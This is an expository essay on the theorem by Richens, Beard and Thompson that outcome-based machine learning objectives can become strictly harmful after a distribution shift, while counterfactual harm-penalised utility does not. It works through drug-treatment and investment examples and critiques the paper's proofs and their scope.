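# Why machine learning policies without counterfactual reasoning can become harmful after a distribution shift

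## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning systems now help people choose actions in medicine, finance, criminal justice and driving. A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Engineers usually arrive at a policy by maximising a score computed from outcomes, such as how long a patient lived or how much money a decision lost. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proved in *Counterfactual harm* that for scores of this kind, under mild conditions, there is some change in the environment (a distribution shift) after which a policy that maximises the score does needless harm, even if the system is retrained in the changed environment. Such policies lack counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened to the same person under a different action.

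### Two treatments with one survival rate

In a hypothetical example, a disease kills half of the people who get no treatment, and doctors have two drugs for it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of that 40% recover anyway, so 80% of patients survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, so its survival rate is also 80%. A system that compares survival rates would rate the two drugs equally.

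Richens and colleagues, who give this example, write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no survey, but the preference is easy to understand because nobody who dies on treatment 1 would have lived without it, whereas treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without treatment.

To quantify the difference, they write the example as a structural causal model. Such a model has an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. In this example, the noise stands for whatever makes individual patients respond differently to the same drug. Once the noise values are set, the equations determine everything else, including what would have happened under an action that nobody took.

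The noise here consists of three independent traits. A patient is robust with probability 0.5, resistant to treatment 1 with probability 0.4, and allergic to treatment 2 with probability 0.2. Under the equation for survival, an untreated patient lives if robust. On treatment 1, a patient lives if robust or not resistant. On treatment 2, a patient lives if not allergic, whether robust or not. The three traits give eight kinds of patient, and multiplying the probabilities shows how many of each kind to expect in a hundred.

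| Robust | Resistant to treatment 1 | Allergic to treatment 2 | Patients per 100 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16 | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | no | no | 24 | lives | lives | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | dies | dies | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
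| no | no | yes | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24 | dies | lives | lives |

The survivors in the last three columns add up to 50, 80 and 80. Twenty patients die on treatment 1, and every one of them would also have died without treatment, so the drug harms nobody. Twenty die on treatment 2 as well. Ten of those are robust people with an allergy, who would have lived had they received nothing. The probability of being such a person is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and that is the harm of treatment 2. (It is 0.1 and not 0.2 because the other ten allergic patients were going to die of the disease.)

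### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Each row of the table gives one individual's three potential outcomes, one for each available treatment. These are Y(0), Y(1) and Y(2), each equal to 1 if the individual would survive and 0 if they would die. No hospital has a table like this, because a real patient receives only one of the treatments and reveals only that outcome. If a patient dies on treatment 2, then Y(2) = 0, and we can't observe Y(0) or Y(1). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which *Problem of causal inference* traces to work by Donald Rubin in 1974 and Paul Holland in 1986.

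*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association (seeing) covers what one observation suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Intervention (doing) covers the effects of an action, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactuals (imagining) cover what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after I took aspirin would have gone away anyway.

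*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which a drug looks quite different from each level of the hierarchy. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else. Physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with hypertension, which in this model only resistant people have.

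In the records, which are observational data, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if a public health official gave the drug to the whole population regardless of symptoms, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody received it. The drug is therefore harmful on average, and it looked good in the records because physicians had been giving it to the people it suited. A randomised trial would reveal the harm, since the experimenter, rather than the physicians, decides who takes the drug. Data from such trials are called interventional data.

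The counterfactual questions are about patients whose treatment and outcome are already known. In this model, the drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who went without it and died, while about 89% of those who went without it and lived would have died if they had taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues computed both figures from the model's equations. They stress that no conceivable experiment could sample the first figure, because patients who have died can't be treated again.

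In the two-treatment example, survival rates belong to the level of doing, and a large enough three-arm trial can estimate the totals of 50, 80 and 80 to any precision. Harm is counterfactual, because it depends on whether the patients who die in one column of the table are the same ones who survive in another. It is the probability that Y(0) = 1 and Y(2) = 0 for the same patient, an event that spans two worlds, one in which the patient doesn't take the drug and one in which the patient does. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) identifies this feature as what separates counterfactuals from interventions, which involve only one world at a time.

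A quantity is identified when unlimited data of a given kind, with the stated assumptions, would determine it exactly. Trial data identify survival rates but do not, in general, identify harm. This limit extends beyond the medical example. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in the measure-theoretic sense, data from one level leave some questions at higher levels unanswered.

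### Harm, benefit and the default action

Richens and colleagues take their definition of harm from moral philosophy, where it is called the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if the person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. The account is disputed. Richens and colleagues add a way to compute harm under this definition.

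They need something to compare with, and "had the agent not performed it" is vague about what happens instead. So they fix a default action, written ā, such as no treatment or standard care. Let x be the context, meaning the things that may bear on the choice or the outcome but that the action cannot change, such as the patient's medical history. Let a be the action, y the outcome, and U(a, x, y) the utility of all this to the person concerned. The counterfactual harm of an action whose outcome is already known is

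h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have produced. The probability is the chance that this person, given what in fact happened, would have had outcome y′ under the default. The second factor is the amount by which they would have been better off. Taking the maximum with zero throws out the cases where they would have been no better off, so that a lucky escape for one patient cannot make up for an injury to another. Counterfactual benefit has the same formula with the two utilities the other way round.

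Suppose patients care only about survival, so utility is 1 for living and 0 for dying, and the default is no treatment. A patient who dies on treatment 2 must have been allergic. Allergy and robustness are independent, so there is a 50% chance that the patient was robust and would have lived without treatment. The harm is therefore 0.5. The expected harm of treatment 2 before anyone takes it is the average over outcomes, which is the 0.2 chance of death times 0.5, or 0.1 again. A patient who dies on treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so the harm is zero.

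The benefits differ too. Of every 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would otherwise have died, and treatment 2 saves 40. Richens and colleagues show that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), because the ten additional patients treatment 2 saves are offset by the ten it kills who would have survived without treatment.

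The choice of default can change how much harm an action is judged to cause. For example, a patient goes without treatment and dies. If the person who did nothing was a bystander with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero because the actual action and the default are the same. If it was a doctor whose guidelines called for treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1, and the table gives an expected harm of 0.3 for doing nothing. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for picking the default. They regard it as part of the question, just as asking whether a drug is effective requires saying what it is compared with. They also don't claim that the default is morally safe, since any action has zero harm relative to itself.

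### What the theorem claims

A factual objective is the expected value of a score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action a, the context x and the outcome y that occurred. Anyone with enough data on these three variables can evaluate it without knowing the structural causal model.

Nearly every score in common use fits this description. Expected utility does, with J = U. The average treatment effect does too, even though it subtracts what happens without treatment. It is the difference between two averages, E[Y(a)] − E[Y(0)], and the second is the same for every action. The action with the largest treatment effect is therefore the one with the best average outcome, so we can use J = y. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the usual score is cumulative reward, the sum of the rewards from each step, with later ones discounted. If we count the whole sequence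 of states as the outcome, this sum can also be calculated from what happened. The same is true of the score from a reward model fitted to human ratings of actions and their results.

An action is strictly harmful if some alternative gives at least as much expected utility and less expected counterfactual harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. Without treatment 1, treatment 2 still kills ten robust patients in a hundred, but it is no longer strictly harmful because the only alternative is to let fifty die, which has lower expected utility. Strictly harmful actions therefore cause needless harm, which anyone with the slightest aversion to harm would avoid. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximises it there sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

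An outcome shift is a change in how outcomes depend on actions and context. Either the equation for the outcome changes or the distribution of its noise does. A drug may stop working, for instance, but an outcome shift can also leave every survival rate unchanged. For example, if allergy to treatment 2 came to occur only in patients who were not robust, 80% would still survive on treatment 2, but its harm would fall from 0.1 to zero.

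The claim assumes a fixed utility function for a person and a fixed default action for each context. Suppose that in some context the utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions, meaning that each action's worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of either of the others. Then for every factual objective J, there is an outcome shift after which J is strictly harmful, meaning that some policy that maximises the expected value of J in the shifted environment has a non-zero probability of taking a strictly harmful action.

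Outcome dependence is a weak condition. In a choice between a drug and no treatment, it fails if, for instance, the patient would rather die treated than live untreated. The theorem shows only that, for each objective, at least one distributional shift leads standard algorithms to pursue harmful policies. It doesn't establish how common such shifts are. The abstract by Richens and colleagues could suggest that any shift is enough, because it describes these algorithms as "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies following distributional shifts".

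The claim also differs from the more familiar complaint that a model can do well on its training data and badly on data from somewhere else. Engineers have long known about this problem, and Pearl lists this lack of adaptability among the main obstacles facing machine learning. In that case the model's predictions are wrong, and fresh data from the new environment can correct them. The theorem applies even if the predictions are perfect. It concerns a policy that maximises J in the shifted environment, so retraining is already assumed.

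Suppose engineers at the first hospital notice that treatment 2 kills robust patients, and they change the score to 1 for a survivor, 0 for a death on treatment 1 or without treatment, and −0.5 for a death on treatment 2. Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 on average and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the system correctly picks treatment 1. At a second hospital, treatment 1 saves everyone who would have died without treatment but kills 20 of every hundred patients, all of them robust. Treatment 2 kills no robust patients, and those who die on it would have died anyway. Survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% on either drug. However many patients the engineers use to retrain the system there, it learns the same survival rates and arrives at the same scores. It therefore keeps picking treatment 1, even though that is now the treatment that kills robust patients.

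The engineers could move the penalty to treatment 1 if they knew they should, but the survival rates at the second hospital would give them no reason to.

This failure differs from the one in the hypertension example, where the records made a bad drug look good. A system that recommended that drug would be treating a correlation as a causal effect, and a randomised trial would correct the error. Richens and colleagues rule out that error by assuming that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, so the records in their setting already give the right causal effects. They also make clear that their remedy, an objective that takes counterfactual harm into account, does not solve older problems. A harm-averse system can still do harm because its causal model is wrong or because it explores unsafely while it learns.

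## The proof that any outcome-based objective can turn harmful

Richens and colleagues prove their claim as the last of four theorems. The proof is fairly short once the reader understands how harm can disappear in an average, which Theorem 1 explains.

### How harm drops out of an average

For any action a in any context x, with ā as the default action,

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

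where b is the counterfactual benefit and h is the counterfactual harm. For the two drugs, as before, the right-hand side is 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1.

The two sides always agree because they agree for each patient. Let d be a patient's utility under the action minus their utility under the default. If d is positive, the patient adds d to the benefit and nothing to the harm. If d is negative, the patient adds the size of the loss to the harm and nothing to the benefit. Either way, benefit minus harm is d. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so average benefit minus average harm equals the average utility under the action minus the average utility under the default.

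That last step holds no matter which of the patients who do well under the action would also have done well under the default. Benefit and harm each depend on this overlap, but the dependence cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Maximising expected utility does not necessarily limit harm. Suppose a manufacturer reformulates treatment 1 so that, in every hundred patients, it saves K more of those the disease would have killed and kills K of those who would have recovered. Survival stays at 80%, so K = 0 and K = 10 are equally good by the standard of a system that maximises survival. Richens and colleagues call such a system indifferent to harm. The term is a little misleading, because expected utility does include the people the drug kills, and gives each of them the same weight as a person the drug saves. Whether equal weighting is right is a moral question that Theorem 1 does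 not settle.

### Giving harm extra weight

If equal weights are the trouble, an obvious remedy is to make them unequal. Richens and colleagues define the harm-penalised utility as

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

where the number λ is the harm aversion. By Theorem 1, the expected value of V is the expected utility of the default, plus the expected benefit of the action, minus (1 + λ) times its expected harm. With λ = 1, for example, an action needs two units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm. Setting λ to zero gives back ordinary expected utility, and a negative λ would reward harm.

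Treatment 1 scores 0.8 for every value of λ because it harms nobody. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive harm aversion favours treatment 1. If treatment 1 is unavailable, the alternative is to leave patients untreated, which scores 0.5, so treatment 2 scores higher only if λ is below 3. A higher λ is not always safer. Above 3, a system that maximises V leaves fifty patients in a hundred to die of the disease rather than give a drug on which twenty die, because ten of those twenty would have lived without it.

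Theorem 2 states that maximising the expected harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, whatever the utility function, the default and the environment, so long as λ is positive. Suppose it were, and that some action a maximised the expected value of V although an alternative a′ had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Then a′ would do at least as well as a on the first term of V and strictly better on the penalty, so it would score higher. But a was supposed to have the highest score, which is a contradiction. (Richens and colleagues print a plus sign in front of λ in the last lines of this proof, where the definition of V requires a minus.)

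The result holds in every environment, so it also holds after every shift. This is possible only because V changes with the environment. A factual score assigns a fixed number to each combination of context, action and outcome, but V can score the same death differently in different environments. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical survival rates, nobody who dies on treatment 1 at the first hospital would have lived without it, so such a death scores 0. At the second hospital, everybody who dies on treatment 1 would have lived without it, so such a death scores −λ, and treatment 2 becomes the better choice. Getting this answer requires the structural causal model of the second hospital, which Theorem 2 assumes is known.

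Theorem 2 also excludes only needless harm. Richens and colleagues give an example in which Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The default is to leave the investment unchanged. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A harm-averse assistant does the same if λ is below about 11.9, and makes the $10 trade if λ is higher. Multiplying by 20 has an expected harm of about $158, but it is not strictly harmful, because no other option gives Alice as high an expected return.

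The example also includes an assistant that uses the standard finance approach to caution, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the expected return. This assistant never makes the clever trade, although the trade cannot leave Alice worse off. It enlarges the bet when the weight on variance is low and cancels the investment when the weight is higher. Variance measures all the uncertainty in Alice's return, including market fluctuations she would have faced without an assistant, whereas harm includes only the losses that the assistant's action causes.

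### The person's own utility

Theorem 3 concerns a system that maximises exactly what the person wants, with no penalty for harm. It needs outcome dependence, the condition that each action's worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of any other. In symbols, for every two different actions aᵢ and aⱼ in a given set,

max U(aᵢ, x, y) > min U(aⱼ, x, y)

where the maximum and minimum run over the outcomes y. If this fails for some pair, one action is at least as good as the other whatever happens, and nobody needs data on outcomes to choose between them.

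The condition lets the proof make actions equally good on average. An action's possible utilities range from that of its worst outcome to that of its best. By changing how likely the outcomes are, an outcome shift can put the action's expected utility anywhere in this range. When the ranges for two actions overlap, some shift gives both the same expected utility while leaving the outcome of each uncertain.

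By Theorem 3, if the person's utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, then there is an outcome shift after which maximising that utility is strictly harmful. For example, suppose that after the shift half of all patients would survive without treatment and half would survive on a drug, and that whether a patient would survive on the drug is independent of whether they would survive without it. Then a quarter of patients would live without the drug and die on it, so its harm is 0.25. No treatment is the default, which has zero harm in every environment. The drug is strictly harmful because it has the same expected utility as the default but more harm, yet a policy of giving it to everyone maximises expected utility.

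This depends on two actions being tied in expected utility. Under the definition, an action is strictly harmful only if an alternative has at least as much expected utility. No alternative can have more than the action that maximises the person's expected utility, so a system that always picks such an action can do strict harm only when there is an exact tie. In the example, a rule to take the default action in a tie would prevent the harm.

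Such a rule changes the objective, and engineers could change it in many other ways. They could penalise deaths on a suspect drug, or fit a reward model to what people say and do. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant that manages Alice's medical care, with a reward that includes feedback from Alice and from clinicians. The clinicians compare the assistant's choices with standard treatment rules and penalise the harmful ones. This might teach the assistant to avoid harm without anyone writing down a causal model, and it might work well in the environment where the clinicians gave their feedback.

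### Three actions and two worlds

Theorem 4 extends the result to every factual objective J, provided that the person's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two others. The proof constructs two shifted environments that require opposite choices but that no factual objective can distinguish.

The proof starts by making the three actions equal in expected utility. For example, utility could be 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, with half of all patients surviving whether they receive the default, action 1 or action 2.

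The next step is to make the potential outcomes independent, so that knowing whether a patient would survive under one action gives no information about the others. Richens and colleagues do this by giving each action its own noise variable and setting the outcome equal to the chosen action's variable. They prove that a model of this form can reproduce any set of outcome probabilities. In the example, for each of actions 1 and 2, a quarter of patients would survive under the default but die under that action, so both actions have a harm of 0.25.

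The last step of the proof changes only how outcomes under action 1 are paired with outcomes under the default. It does this in two opposite ways, producing a harsher world and a milder one. The table gives the number of each kind of patient per hundred.

| Under the default | Under the other action | Action 2, all worlds | Action 1, starting world | Action 1, harsher world | Action 1, milder world |
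|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 25 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| lives | dies | 25 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| dies | lives | 25 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| dies | dies | 25 | 25 | 15 | 35 |

In every column, 50 patients survive under the default (the top two rows) and 50 survive under the other action, so the survival rates do not change. The harm is in the row for patients who live under the default and die under the other action. The harm from action 1 is 0.35 in the harsher world, where the action tends to reverse what would have happened to a patient, and 0.15 in the milder world, where it tends to leave the outcome as it was. The harm from action 2 is 0.25 throughout.

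Action 2 is therefore the better choice in the harsher world, and action 1 in the milder one. For any factual objective J, the expected value of each action is half of J's score for surviving on that action plus half of its score for dying on it. These expected values are the same in both worlds, so J ranks the actions the same way in both. If J ranks action 1 higher, maximising J leads to the more harmful action in the harsher world; if it ranks action 2 higher, this happens in the milder world. If J scores them equally, then in each world some policy that maximises J picks the more harmful action.

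An extra penalty for deaths on one drug, like the one at the two hospitals, doesn't prevent the harm either. If the penalty falls on action 2, the system picks action 1, which in the harsher world harms ten more patients in every hundred than action 2. If the penalty falls on action 1 instead, the system picks action 2, which is the more harmful choice in the milder world.

The proof compares only the other two actions, although the default also gives 50% survival and does no harm. An objective with a big enough bonus for the default would choose it in every world and would never be strictly harmful. The two-hospital example avoids this problem by making both drugs much better than no treatment, so an objective that gives reasonable weight to survival has to choose between them.

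### The size and sign of the shift

Richens and colleagues describe the last step with a single number, φ. They add φ to the probability of each case in which the default and action 1 have the same result (both good or both bad) and subtract it from the probability of each case in which the results differ. Each overall survival rate is the sum of one probability raised by φ and one lowered by φ, so the rates do not change. The only limit on φ is that no probability may fall below zero, which in the example keeps φ between −0.25 and 0.25.

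The expected harm of action 1 then changes by φ times the quantity

Δ₀₀ + Δ₁₁ − Δ₁₀ − Δ₀₁

Each Δ is the harm in one of the four cases. The first subscript is the result under the default and the second is the result under action 1, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. When only survival matters, Δ₁₀ is 1 and the rest are 0, because action 1 does harm only if the patient dies under it but would have lived under the default. The whole quantity is then −1, and the harm of action 1 is 0.25 − φ. In the table, φ is −0.1 in the harsher world and 0.1 in the milder one.

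At φ = 0.25, the same patients survive under action 1 as under the default, so action 1 harms nobody. At φ = −0.25, every patient survives under exactly one of the two, and action 1 harms half of all patients. The survival rate is 50% at both values of φ and at every value in between.

Richens and colleagues conclude instead that the quantity multiplying φ is positive, so that a positive φ makes action 1 more harmful. But by their own steps, Δ₀₁ is zero and Δ₀₀ + Δ₁₁ is less than Δ₁₀, which makes the quantity negative. They have therefore swapped the labels on their two shifted environments. The theorem still holds, because the proof needs one environment in which action 1 is more harmful than before and one in which it is less harmful, and either can have the positive φ.

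The conditions also have a small gap. The quantity is negative only if utility varies with the outcome under both the default and action 1, which the definition of outcome dependence does not guarantee. For example, if the default were to keep money in an account with a fixed payout, the quantity would be zero and the shift would not change the harm.

### When the two harms start out unequal

In the example, both actions began with a harm of 0.25, so a small shift in either direction was enough to reverse their order. But the harms can differ from the start, even when expected utilities are equal and outcomes are independent. Suppose utility is the number of years a patient goes on to live. The default and action 2 each give 10 years with probability 0.5 and otherwise none. Action 1 gives 20 years with probability 0.25 and otherwise none. All three have an expected utility of 5 years.

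Action 2 has a 0.25 chance of giving the patient no years when the default would have given 10, so its harm is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 years. For action 1 the chance is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so its harm is 3.75 years. Changing how the outcomes of action 1 correlate with those of the default can raise its harm to 5 years but can't lower it below 2.5. An objective that prefers action 2 would therefore never choose the more harmful action, and the argument from the two worlds would fail.

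Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by mixing action 1 with the default, taking action 1 with some probability q and the default otherwise. All the actions have the same expected utility, so the mixture does too. The default does no harm, so the mixture's harm is q times that of action 1. Setting q to 2/3 reduces the mixture's harm to 2.5 years, the same as action 2's. A shift of φ = −0.075 or φ = 0.075 then moves the mixture above or below action 2, as the next table shows.

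| Option | Expected years of life | Harm in the starting world | Harm in the harsher world | Harm in the milder world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 5 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Action 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mixed action (q = 2/3) | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

The rest of the argument is the same as before, with the mixed action in place of action 1. The outcome probabilities are the same in the harsher and milder worlds, so any factual objective ranks the mixed action and action 2 the same way in both, and therefore ranks them wrongly in one of the worlds. The proof restricts the system to these two options, so it can't choose action 1 or the default separately. This choice is more artificial than the one between two drugs, but a designer who can pick the environment doesn't need it if the two harms can be made equal from the start.

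### Which scores the argument covers

Unlike Theorem 3, this argument doesn't always need a tie. Suppose J strictly prefers action 1 in the three-action example. A small enough rise in survival under action 2, to just above 50%, then leaves J's preference unchanged. After that rise, a system that maximises J in the harsher world chooses an action with a lower survival rate and more harm. The argument still needs an exact tie when the objective ranks actions exactly as the person's utility does.

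The proof uses only the fact that J's expected value depends only on the outcome probabilities of each action taken separately. It therefore also applies to some scores that do not fit the definition of a factual objective, such as the cautious investment assistant's score, which uses variance. Variance is not the average of a fixed score for each outcome, but it can be calculated from the probabilities of an action's outcomes, so it too is the same in both worlds.

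Some scores that refer to counterfactual outcomes have the same limitation. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) examines losses that depend on all of a person's potential outcomes, including those under actions nobody took. It assumes strong ignorability, which means that no hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. Under this assumption, the expected loss is identified if and only if the loss is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. The expected value of such a sum depends only on the outcome probabilities under each action, so it is the same in the harsher world and the milder one.

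Counterfactual harm is not additive. In the survival example, it equals 1 if the patient would have lived under the default action but dies under the chosen one, and 0 otherwise. No sum of separate terms for the two outcomes can reproduce these values. Only a non-additive score can therefore distinguish the two worlds, but outcome data don't determine the expected value of such a score without further assumptions about the causal model.

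## When the guarantee holds and when it does not

Theorem 4 guarantees only that a harmful shift exists for each factual objective. It does not establish how likely that shift is or how large the harm would be. How worrying the theorem is for a real system therefore depends on how closely the system matches the conditions of the proof.

### Some shift, but not any shift

Richens and colleagues worded the claim more carefully in an early draft. In the abstract of their second version, from May 2022, they wrote that standard algorithms are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies "in certain environments". The version they published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has the broader phrase "following distributional shifts" instead.

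The harm can be tiny, because the proof works even if the harms of actions 1 and 2 differ by only one patient in a thousand. In the three-action example, the difference could be as large as 250 in a thousand.

The shift may have to be very large, however. In the proof, it gives all three actions the same expected utility, no matter how far apart they were in training. If one drug saved 95% of patients during training and the other saved 60%, the shift has to eliminate a gap of 35 percentage points, and engineers may have good reason to think that the drugs would not work equally well at any hospital. The two-hospital example is less far-fetched because the survival rates in it never change.

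The guarantee can fail when we know which shifts are possible. Suppose pharmacologists know that a drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it, at any hospital. The harsher world from the proof is then impossible. Statisticians call this kind of assumption monotonicity. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* proves that under a monotonicity restriction, with outcomes that take only two values, every counterfactual loss is additive. Outcome data then determine its expected value, provided that no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome. But the grounds for assuming monotonicity must come from outside these data, such as from knowledge of how the drug works.

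### What depends on an exact tie

Read literally, Theorem 3 applies only when two actions are exactly tied. If the survival rates at a new hospital could fall anywhere in a continuous range, the probability of such a tie is zero.

Part of the problem is the definition of strict harm. Suppose half of all patients survive without treatment, 50.1% survive on a drug, and the two outcomes are independent. In every 10,000 patients, the drug saves 2,505 who would have died and kills 2,495 who would have lived. The drug is not strictly harmful, because no alternative has as high a survival rate. Yet a system with a harm aversion of just 0.005 would not give it. By Theorem 1, an expected utility maximiser makes such trades even when the options are not tied in expected utility.

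Theorem 4 depends less on exact numbers, because an objective that scores the worse action strictly higher still does so when the numbers change a little. In the earlier example, treatment 2 killed robust patients at the first hospital, and the engineers subtracted 0.5 for each death on it. At the second hospital, treatment 1 kills 20 robust patients in every hundred and treatment 2 harms nobody. If the survival rate on treatment 2 there is s instead of 80%, the system scores treatment 2 at s − 0.5(1 − s) and treatment 1 at 0.8, so it chooses treatment 1 whenever s is below about 86.7%. If s is also at least 80%, treatment 1 is strictly harmful, because treatment 2 saves at least as many people and harms nobody.

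The same calculation with other penalties shows how the range grows.

| Penalty for a death on treatment 2 | Survival rates on treatment 2 at which giving treatment 1 maximises the score and is strictly harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 80% |
| 0.1 | 80% to 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 80% to 86.7% |
| 1 | 80% to 90% |

With no penalty, the score is the patient's own utility, and the range of second hospitals at which using it causes needless harm shrinks to the single point where the two drugs tie. As the engineers raise the penalty to prevent more harm at the first hospital, that range widens.

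Anyone who compares the survival rates can see part of this failure. If 86% of patients survive on treatment 2 and the system keeps giving treatment 1, six more patients in every hundred die than would on treatment 2. The survival rates don't show whether those extra deaths are justified. At the first hospital, an 86% survival rate on treatment 2 would mean that 14% of patients were allergic and that the drug killed seven robust patients in every hundred. The engineers intended the system to accept six more deaths overall to avoid killing those seven. At the second hospital, the system accepts the same loss at the same survival rates without protecting anyone.

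### An objective that never leaves the default

An objective that scores 1 for the default action and 0 for any other action is never strictly harmful, whatever the shift. It is a factual objective because it depends only on the action and the context, and a policy maximises it only by always taking the default. An action is strictly harmful only if some alternative has less expected harm, and no alternative can have less than the default's zero.

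Theorem 4 is supposed to cover every factual objective, so this exception makes it false as stated. The proof leaves out the exception because it covers only the choice between action 2 and either action 1 or a mixture of action 1 with the default.

In the survival example, the theorem is easy to repair. It holds for every factual objective that strictly prefers a drug to the default for at least some survival rates. To see why, take such rates, with none at exactly 0 or 100%, and give the other drug the same survival rate as the preferred one. The objective will still choose one of the drugs. Whichever it chooses, there is a world in which that drug's deaths fall more heavily than the other's on people who would have lived under the default.

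For example, suppose the score is 1 for survival plus a bonus of 0.4 for giving no treatment. If 10% of patients survive untreated and 90% survive on either drug, no treatment scores 0.5 on average and each drug scores 0.9. The system therefore gives a drug, and the theorem applies to the system. With a bonus above 1, the system would choose the default of no treatment in every environment.

A system that avoids harm by treating nobody lets the disease kill patients whom a drug would have saved. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) aims to keep the harm rate, the probability that a patient does worse under the policy than without treatment, below a chosen limit. A similarly trivial solution is to give the drug to a random 5% of patients, which keeps the harm rate to at most 5% even if the drug kills everyone who takes it. The paper rejects this policy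 because it does little for patients' welfare, and instead tries to detect the people whom the treatment would harm.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) take a middle course in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*. They start from a baseline policy and look for changes that raise average welfare while keeping the worst-case harm under a limit. Under their conditions, the best plan ranks patient groups by a priority score and moves any group that changes treatment directly to its best treatment. Reanalyzing a multi-arm breast cancer trial, they found that accounting for harm could change which treatments looked less worth testing further in which patients.

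For cases where nobody knows the causal model, Richens and colleagues similarly suggest penalising an upper bound on harm instead of the harm itself. This ensures that an action's benefit outweighs its harm by at least the chosen ratio. The system could still cause needless harm, because a bound calculated from survival rates is the same for both drugs and at both hospitals, so the system would have no reason to prefer either drug. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes this weakness of worst-case methods, which may fail to recommend any policy, and adds that having more treatments often makes it worse.

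### The safe system gets the answer in advance

Theorem 2 shows that a harm-averse system stays safe after every shift, and Theorem 4 shows that almost every factual objective can become harmful after some shift. But the theorems assume that the two systems get different information about the new environment. The system with the factual objective gets new outcome data, while the harm-averse system gets the structural causal model, including the equations that determine who would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation and write that it is unlikely to be valid in complex domains.

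Without the model, no learner can do better than chance at both hospitals. Suppose a learner studies the survival rates, then gives treatment 1 with probability p and treatment 2 otherwise. The data look the same at both hospitals, so p is the same too. The probability of giving the strictly harmful treatment is 1 − p at the first hospital and p at the second. These add up to 1, so the probability is at least one half at one of the hospitals, which is no better than a coin toss. More data of the same kind won't help. A doctor who knew only the survival rates would face the same limit.

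Counterfactual reasoning can make things worse if it starts from the wrong model. A system that used the first hospital's causal model at the second would calculate that treatment 1 harms nobody. It would then give treatment 1 to everyone, and all the survival rates it collected would fit its model.

Suppose the engineers have the correct model and the system does not. Within a single known environment, harm-penalised utility is a fixed number for each combination of context, action and outcome, so it is a factual score. At the second hospital, an ordinary algorithm that maximised this score would choose treatment 2 without doing any counterfactual inference, because the engineers would already have done that inference.

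The contrast between "standard" and "counterfactual" learners is misleading. Someone has to reason about counterfactuals, but this protects patients only if they have correct information about who would have lived anyway. The theorem shows that outcome data do not contain this information, not that a learner with a different architecture could extract it.

Ordinary learners can handle some counterfactual preferences but not others. In an example from *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, a judge can release an arrestee, order electronic supervision, or detain the arrestee until trial. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. This regret depends on one potential outcome, so a learner can estimate its average from similar people whom judges released. The judge may also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime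 that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two potential outcomes for the same person, and outcome data don't determine its average.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. An agent adapts well if its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, stays below some bound. A sufficiently robust learner might therefore learn the causal model it needs.

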